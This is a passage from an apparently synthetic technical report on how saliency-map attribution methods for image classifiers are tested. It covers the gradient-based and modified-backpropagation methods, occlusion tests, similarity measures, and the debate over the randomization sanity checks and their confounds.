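# Testing explanation methods with planted biases and sanity checks

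## What is a saliency map, and why is it hard to check?

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an image mattered most to a machine-learning model's output. The brighter an area is, the more its pixels influenced the output. An attribution method produces the map by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and a medical system could use one to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction. For an ordinary model, nobody knows which map is right. Sanity checks and planted-bias tests are two attempts to judge the methods despite this.

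Saliency maps are usually applied to image classifiers, neural networks that take in the brightness of every pixel (three numbers per pixel for a color image) and return a score for each class they can recognize, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The network predicts the class with the highest score. Below, S(x) is the score of one chosen class on the image x. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early work on saliency maps, uses the raw score, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

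An attribution method takes a model and an image and returns one number per pixel. If it returned the same numbers for an image whatever the model had learned, it would only be filtering the image, and nobody could use it to find out what the model does.

### The main methods

Suppose first that the score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. Then the size of each weight is a natural measure of importance. A deep network is far more complicated than that, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights of the approximation are the gradient:

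Gradient(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign and, in color images, kept the largest of the three color-channel values for each pixel. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, as in training.

The gradient can be zero even for an input that affected the output, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU is a unit that lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

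A common variation multiplies the gradient by the pixel values themselves:

Gradient times input = x ⊙ ∂S(x)/∂x

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The maps tend to look sharper. Some of that sharpness may come straight from the photograph, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out, and there is an odd side effect too. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0. A network could correctly recognize a black ball on a white background and the ball would never light up in the map.

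Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by means of a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there". For images this is usually a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has traveled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

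In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. A black baseline brings back the problem with the black ball, because a black pixel is identical to the baseline and so gets a score of 0.

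SmoothGrad can sit on top of any of these methods. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map E for each noisy copy, and averages:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ), with each gₙ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues average saliency maps over noisy copies of an image because gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Judging by eye, they settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

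Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also deletes every negative signal on the way down, so that only evidence in favor of the class survives:

Rˡ = Rˡ⁺¹ × 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] × 1[fˡ > 0]

Here R is the signal that travels backward, l is the layer number, fˡ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp, but Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, noted that the result is not a true gradient.

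Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its Z cells, add the grids up, and keep the positive part:

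αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For VGG, a widely used network, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, so the stretched-out map shows only a blurry region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

This report also discusses three other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score, splits it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one standard version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple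 model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses an idea from game theory to estimate each feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

### "Importance" has more than one meaning

These methods can give different answers even for a simple linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments, and f is the predicted capital after ten years, with w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 10. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the prediction is $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000. The methods differ on which investment mattered more.

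| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | x₂ |
| SmoothGrad (on the gradient) | 1.05 | 10 | x₂ |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 105,000 | 10,000 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (100,000, 0) | 0 | 10,000 | x₂ |

None of these rows contains a mistake. The gradient shows which investment would return more on the next dollar, which is the second. Gradient times input shows how much of the $115,000 came from each investment, and most of it came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one. The last row, which goes beyond their example, compares the investor with someone who made only the first investment. Against that baseline, the first investment explains none of the difference, because it is the same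 in both cases.

Even with an agreed purpose and baseline, two methods can give different answers. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The game-theoretic calculation behind SHAP gives each variable one half, since the output stays at 0 until both variables have moved off the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, conceded that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

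In practice, attribution methods disagree widely. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of importance). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Two maps that differ may both be accurate because they show different quantities, so a test has to specify what a map should show.

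### The missing ground truth

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. It can have either property without the other, and someone who has only the saliency map can judge only whether it is plausible.

If a network labels an image "bird" and the saliency map highlights the bird's outline, the network may have used the bird. But an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that traces sharp changes in brightness, would also outline the bird without using a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge-detector output with real saliency maps and found some of them strikingly similar. A viewer who already knows the answer is "bird" will read the outline as a reason for that answer. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favors methods that match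 people's expectations and may penalize methods that track the network more closely.

A map that looks wrong is as hard to interpret as one that looks right. Raw gradient maps are full of scattered bright specks, which may be an artifact of the method or may show that the network depends on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out in advance that the network depends on them. A strange map can also reveal a problem in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. It did well on other images from the same search but reached only 82% on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles because the training data was biased, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. Somebody who expected the maps to highlight medical equipment might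 have blamed Grad-CAM instead. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the classes the same size, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

That map was believable because of evidence from outside it, namely the gender counts and the network's tendency to label female doctors as nurses. Without such evidence, a strange map could be due to either the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the two, so they turned to mathematical requirements like completeness. Those requirements rule out some methods but do not establish that any particular map is faithful.

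Human annotations are an unreliable check on a saliency map, because they record where the object is, or what a person would use to recognize it, and a network may use something else. Many image collections come with boxes that annotators drew around the objects, and a test called the pointing game counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside the box. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow and fail the pointing game, while a method that merely redraws the main object would highlight the dog and pass.

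Comparing maps with records of human attention has the same problem, because even a perfect correlation would show only that the maps agree with people. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to answer questions about pictures. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, they found a rank correlation of 0.136, which is better than chance.

### Covering pixels instead

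A saliency map can be checked without relying on human opinion by covering part of the image and measuring how the class score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of images to find out which parts a classifier needed. The occlusion test uses this idea to test attribution methods, and the usual reference for it is Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The tester ranks the pixels by their scores in the map, covers or scrambles the top few, runs the image through the network again, and records how far the class score has fallen. As the tester repeats this with more pixels, the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful.

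The weakness is that a photograph with hundreds of blacked-out pixels looks unlike the training data, so the score may drop sharply for that reason alone, whether or not the missing pixels carried the evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and later researchers have tried to reduce the problem. Some blur the pixels instead of blacking them out. Others use an approach called remove and retrain, in which they also cover the top-ranked pixels throughout the training set and train a new network on the result. The covered images then resemble the training data, but the new network is not the one the maps were supposed to explain, and training it again for each number of covered pixels takes a lot of computation.

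The result of an occlusion test can also depend on how many pixels the tester covers. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a method that blanks one pixel at a time. At first, covering the pixels ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method changed the score faster. From about 20 pixels on, integrated gradients did better. Pixels often carry redundant information, so deleting any one of them changes little while deleting the group changes a lot, and a single ranking cannot capture both facts. An occlusion test is still much better evidence than a pleasing picture, but it measures a mixture of the map's quality and the network's reaction to damaged images, in unknown proportions.

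### How to measure whether two maps are alike

Many tests compare two saliency maps, and two measures of similarity are common. One is rank correlation, which sorts the pixels in each map from most to least important and compares the two orders, ignoring the sizes of the scores. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

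The signs of the scores affect how similar two saliency maps appear. Suppose three pixels score 5, −4 and 1 in one map and −5, 4 and −1 in another. The rank correlation between the maps is −1. If the researcher first drops the minus signs, as many do when displaying saliency maps, the correlation is 1. The same two maps can therefore count as opposite or identical, depending on a choice that may look like a plotting detail.

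SSIM, the structural similarity index, is closer to what a person would notice. It compares two images in small windows by their average brightness, their contrast, and whether they get lighter and darker in the same places, then averages the results over all the windows. Identical images score 1, and images with no common structure score near 0. Two maps that both trace the outline of the same bird can get a high SSIM even if they assign the most importance to different parts of the outline.

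Both measures compare one map with another, so the meaning of a high score depends on the second map. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference and found an average rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation over 2,510 images. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It is some evidence, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the occlusion maps were made from images with patches missing.

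Two other strategies don't need a trusted reference map of an ordinary model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomizing the model, by replacing its learned weights with random ones or training it on shuffled labels, and checking whether the map changes. Other researchers plant a bias by training a model to depend on a cue they chose, so they know beforehand what a faithful map should highlight.

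## What are the randomization sanity checks, and which methods failed them?

Adebayo and colleagues use two randomization checks. The parameter randomization test randomizes the network's weights, and the label randomization test randomizes its training labels. In both, a saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change once that learning is gone.

Both tests are based on the idea of an invariance, a change to the model or the data that leaves an attribution method's output the same. Every method has invariances, and some are harmless for most purposes. For example, adding 5 to a class score for every image does not change the gradient map. Other invariances make a method useless for a particular task. If replacing a network's weights leaves the map the same, the map cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user can safely reject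 a method for a task after finding an invariance that is incompatible with the task.

### Replacing the weights

The main form of the parameter randomization test is a cascade that starts at the output. The tester computes a map for an image with the trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. The tester computes the map again for the same image and measures how similar it is to the original. Next, the tester randomizes the layer below as well, computes another map, and continues until no learned weights remain.

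Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet, in 17 stages, mostly one block of layers at a time. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reports that Inception v3 classified 97% of 1,000 test images correctly before any randomization.

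In a cascade, every layer above the one just randomized is already random, so it is hard to tell how much any single layer contributes. The second form of the test therefore randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. They computed the rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and for the ImageNet maps they also computed SSIM and compared the directions of the edges in each map. As a baseline, they compared real maps from 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates shared structure.

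The gradient passed because its maps changed as the randomization moved down the network. Grad-CAM's maps also changed, and Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing. Judged by SSIM, it would have failed, because its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that did fail.

The two methods that failed were guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, whose maps hardly changed in either form of the test. In one demonstration, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a copy with completely random weights.

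Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the bird in the original photograph was still visible in both methods' maps. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class was now random. Researchers disagree about whether the signs should count, and therefore about whether these methods failed.

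Part of the result for the two failing methods came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different guided backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept both methods' maps unchanged even after the randomization reached the early layers. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, pixel for pixel, as the guided backpropagation maps. They should have differed, because Grad-CAM gives some areas of the image no weight. Adebayo and colleagues later posted a correction alongside their code, saying that guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but that randomizing the lower layers distorts its maps. The X-ray demonstration randomized every layer, so the bug may have affected it.

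The corrected finding is narrower but still damaging to guided backpropagation. The method produces the same map for a working network as for one with a random top layer, which can no longer classify images correctly.

### Shuffling the labels

Unlike a network with random weights, the network in the label randomization test has been trained, but it has learned nothing about the task. The tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a network of the same design on the relabeled images. Because the labels no longer have anything to do with the pictures, the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images, though it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels,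 using the same test images for both.

They illustrate the logic with medical scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation did somewhat better than in the first test because its maps visibly changed, but for the network trained on shuffled labels they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly recognizable. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily mistake it for an explanation of a working classifier.

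This test is harder to interpret than the first because, as another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues pointed out, the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. The strokes of a handwritten 3 identify it as a 3 and also distinguish it from the thousands of other images the network had to memorize. Two networks could then use the same pixels for different purposes, and a faithful map would look similar for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the experiments as a whole, arguing that the choice of tasks confounded the results.

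### Why a random network can produce a convincing map

In gradient times input, the multiplication by the input largely determines what the explanation looks like. Pixels with the value 0 always score 0, and pixels with large values tend to get large scores, positive or negative. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network and multiplied an image x by two unrelated random vectors, u and v. The structure of the image dominated both products, x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v, especially for sparse images such as MNIST digits, which are mostly black.

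This also explains the gap between the two rank correlations. When signs are ignored, a digit's black background ranks lowest in both products and its strokes rank highest, so the two rankings agree. When signs are kept, the background ranks in the middle, and each stroke pixel ranks near the top or bottom depending on the sign of its random multiplier. The multipliers in u and v are unrelated, so the correlation disappears.

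Integrated gradients also contains a multiplication by the input, or by the input minus the baseline. A linear model, S(x) = w · x, shows this most simply. The gradient is w, so a model with random weights gives a map of pure noise. For integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues derive (x − x′) ⊙ w/2, where x′ is the baseline. The factor of one half is a slip. The standard definition takes the gradient with respect to the network's input at each point along the path, and for a linear model that gradient is w everywhere. Its average is also w, which gives

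IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ w

Completeness confirms it, because these scores add up to w · x − w · x′, the full difference between the two outputs, while the halved scores would add up to only half of it. In the example of the two investments, the halved scores would add up to only $57,500 of the $115,000. The slip does not affect the argument, since halving every score changes neither the order of the pixels nor the picture, and with random weights the map is still a noisy copy of the input.

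Even without any multiplication by the image, a map can pick up the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a very small convolutional network, which slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is active and 0 otherwise. Away from the border of the image, the gradient for a pixel is

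∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, where k and l each take the values −1, 0 and 1

The pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula. With the weights fixed, the gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. In an evenly lit patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient, which is the sum of the nine weights if the ReLUs are active and zero if they are not. Where the sky meets a roof, some of the nine may switch on or off, which changes the gradient. The outline of the roof then appears in the map even if the weights are random.

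An edge detector doesn't depend on the model or its training data, so neither randomization changes its output. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some attribution methods also amount to a form of image processing. When they multiplied an image by the output of an edge detector, the result looked much like the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps.

The resemblance is weaker evidence against a method than the randomization results, which show whether its edges stay the same when the network changes. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues objected that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map full of edges may be a faithful account of it. Larger networks also process edges.

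Some of what a map shows may also come from the network's architecture, which stays intact when randomizing the weights erases what the network learned. A convolutional network's small filters preserve an image's layout and respond to local contrast even before training. The earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment in which features from an untrained network classified MNIST digits with only 2% error.

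### Methods that alter the backward pass

Guided backpropagation produces recognizable pictures even though it does not multiply by the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image.

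The idea is easiest to see for one small patch of the image, y. Suppose each filter wᵢ computes ReLU(wᵢ · y), and the class score is the sum of these values weighted by numbers vᵢ. The two methods then give

Gradient = Σ vᵢwᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

Guided backpropagation = Σ vᵢwᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0 and vᵢ > 0

A filter is active only if it points partly in the direction of the image patch y. Random filters that meet this condition differ in every other direction, but those differences cancel out when many filters are added, so their sum points along y. In guided backpropagation, the weights vᵢ on the filters are all positive, so the patch builds up, and the recovered patches together form the image. In the ordinary gradient, about half the weights are negative, so the patch cancels out too and the map is noise.

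Reconstructing the image takes only a realistic number of filters because each filter covers a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors are enough for an error below 0.1. In a network where every unit takes in the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

Training changes the map but does not make it specific to a class. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial recovery of the image. In VGG-16, a VGG network with 16 layers of weights, they found that the units just above the convolutional layers all send back nearly the same picture, so the combined map looks the same no matter how the top layers weight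 those units.

Nie and colleagues supported this with several experiments. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the two gradient maps were much further apart, on average, than the two guided backpropagation maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labeled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. When they randomized only the layers above the convolutional ones, the guided backpropagation map barely changed, which agrees with the corrected result of the parameter randomization test.

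Other methods fail for a related reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation has several versions. The one that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks takes both positive and negative contributions into account. A popular alternative, which produces cleaner maps, keeps only the positive ones. If unit i in the lower layer has the output hᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to unit j above, then i receives the relevance

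Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [wᵢⱼhᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖⱼhₖ]⁺ ) Rⱼ

where [z]⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each step down the network multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix that has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. Multiplying C by any vector v gives (γᵀv)c, which is always the same vector c, only scaled. Since software rescales saliency maps before displaying them, the scaling makes no difference, apart from an occasional flip of sign.

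A network with two units in each layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the rule always sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and splits the second unit's relevance 40–60. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split is 70–30 after one layer, 61–39 after two, and about 57–43 after four. If it all starts on the second unit, the split is 40–60 after one layer, 52–48 after two, and also about 57–43 after four, so by then the starting unit hardly matters. In a full network, the starting point is the class being explained, and the layers nearest the output have the least influence on the map.

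Real convolutional networks converge more slowly than fully connected ones, so Sixt and colleagues also ran the parameter randomization test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, with 200 images. Seven methods that alter the backward pass failed:

- the positive-only version of layer-wise relevance propagation
- deep Taylor decomposition
- excitation backpropagation
- PatternAttribution
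- DeconvNet
- guided backpropagation
- RectGrad

For the methods that failed, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. These methods also produced nearly the same map whichever class they were explaining. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". SSIM between the maps for the true class and a random class was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and also found that several of these methods were invariant to the higher layers.

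DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, was the only altered method that passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other as they are passed back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other altered methods, which is good evidence that discarding negative contributions causes the problem.

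The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation and RectGrad, because their extra filtering step is not a matrix multiplication. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation for both these methods and the ones the theorem covers. They argue that all of these methods remove negative terms as they work backward through the network, and that what remains at each layer aligns with the activity the image produced there. Random weights do not disrupt this process as long as they favor no particular direction.

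Their account makes a different prediction from the rank-one theorem. If the top layers have almost no influence, no change to them should matter much. Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. These methods therefore respond to some changes in the upper layers, and their failure is partly due to the kind of change the parameter randomization test makes.

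### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing the checks are inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the training data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, and explaining the relationship a model has learned. Their abstract also describes some methods as independent of both the model and the data. That description is too strong for guided backpropagation, because its maps depend on the model's lower layers.

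Whether failing a sanity check matters depends on how the explanation is used. Sixt and colleagues discuss networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain and its local signs are enough to predict it, so a map that reflects only the early layers may still be useful. Such a map would not help explain why a network confused two breeds of dog.

People who look at the maps are unlikely to notice the problem. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* included a study in which participants judged a model with a re-initialized top layer. They rejected it because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of the maps.

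Passing these tests proves much less about a method than failing them does. Adebayo and colleagues presented them as checks to run before using a method, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and one of their reviewers wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones. A program that used a network's weights to generate random static would pass both tests, because any change to the weights would produce different static. Researchers have nevertheless ranked methods by how much their explanations change, and *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, 2023) examines the weaknesses of this practice.

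## Does failing a sanity check prove that a method ignores the model?

A failed sanity check does not prove on its own that an attribution method ignores the model. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned in 2018 that if the network changes and the map stays similar, the method is insensitive to the network. Sarpong and Commey reason the same way in their 2026 checklist, where they write that an attribution that doesn't change with the weights is not explaining the model. But a method can fail the check for two other reasons. The similarity measure may give a high score to maps that differ in important ways, or both networks may respond to the same parts of the image, in which case even a faithful method would produce similar maps.

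### Similarity that comes from the measure

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, raised the problem of measurement in *A Note About*, their response to the earlier workshop version of Adebayo and colleagues' work. The workshop version had reported high rank correlations between the maps of trained and randomized networks. Sundararajan and Taly examined only integrated gradients on MNIST, though they suspected other methods and tasks had the same problem.

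Their explanation starts with the black pixels, which always score 0 when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two networks will agree on most of the map. If the researcher also drops the minus signs, these zeros go to the bottom of both rankings.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two networks put the remaining two pixels in opposite orders. The maps disagree completely about the only pixels with a score, but their rank correlation is 0.975, because the eight zeros are at the bottom of both lists. For a large image in which a fraction p of the pixels score 0 in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

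ρ ≈ 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This comes to 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized image were zero.

They then repeated the parameter randomization test on 50 MNIST images and calculated the correlation in three ways.

| Calculation | Rank correlation after randomization |
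|---|---|
| Signs dropped, all pixels | close to 1 |
| Signs dropped, black pixels left out | about 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0 |

Leaving out the black pixels made the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps drop to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. That is about as low as this measure can go for two maps of the same digit, unless they are systematically opposed. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so a bright pixel in the middle of a stroke tends to get a larger score than a faint one at the edge, even when the weights are random. Sundararajan and Taly measured this effect separately and found an average correlation of 0.424 between two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers. Keeping the signs removes this correlation, because the signs are random too.

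Sundararajan and Taly also blamed the way researchers draw the maps. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers were randomized. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores, which by completeness equals the change in the class score from the baseline to the image, also approached 0 as more layers became random. Rescaling hides this change, because software that stretches every map to the same range of brightness makes a randomized network's small scores look as strong as the trained network's.

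Adebayo and colleagues replied in their later paper by reporting the correlation both with and without signs. The bird was still visible even though the signed correlation was zero, and they treated this mismatch as a warning because people look at the picture, not the correlation. They also argued that a picture usually can't show completeness, so losing the attributions' total should not affect how people perceive the map.

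Adebayo and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in the published version of their random-vector experiment, and the input still dominated, although a reviewer had suspected that its influence was mainly a feature of MNIST. Black pixels can't explain the result on photographs, which contain few of them.

The signs and the total of integrated gradients' scores depend on the weights, so the method does not ignore the model. But the usual picture of those scores, which leaves out the signs, can still be nearly useless for telling a working network from a broken one. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that researchers need to study how people read such pictures, and they did not claim that the method was trustworthy. Their argument also doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the input and so has no zeros of this kind.

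Other measures can mislead in the same way. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a small medical-image classifier that produces its own map, with a positive score for each of 196 patches of the image. After randomizing all the weights, Angelakis still found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the old and new maps, where 1 means that the scores have identical proportions. But the rank correlation between the maps was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

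Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. If the scores in each map vary independently by about 20% around their average, the cosine similarity is roughly 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, although the maps have only their evenness in common. The classifier's map would fail the test under cosine similarity and pass under either of the other two measures.

Researchers have not settled on a measure of similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder's argument that some features of the image survive when the top layers are random. It keeps the rank correlation of unsigned scores, which shared zeros can inflate.

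### Similarity that comes from the task

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map for a trained network should highlight that digit. A faithful map for a random network might highlight it too, because an untrained convolutional network already responds to strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps here are not evidence about the attribution method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show a single centered object that matches the label.

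They express the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The graph has four variables:

- T, the task, meaning a particular distribution of images and labels
- X, the image
- M, which is 1 for the network trained on the task and 0 for a random network
- S, the saliency map

The image and the network both affect the map (X → S and M → S). The task affects the network, because it determines what the network learns (T → M), and it affects the image, because the test images come from the task (T → X). This creates a second route between the network and the map, M ← T → X → S, which does not involve the network's effect on the map. Statisticians call such a route a back-door path and call the task, the variable at its fork, a confounder.

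The standard remedy, back-door adjustment, is to calculate the effect separately for each value of the confounder and then average the results. For an image x, Yona and Greenfeld get

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(T = t | X = x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original sanity checks calculated this difference only for ordinary tasks such as recognizing digits. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to use only ordinary tasks, because those are the tasks in which trained and random networks are likely to respond to the same object.

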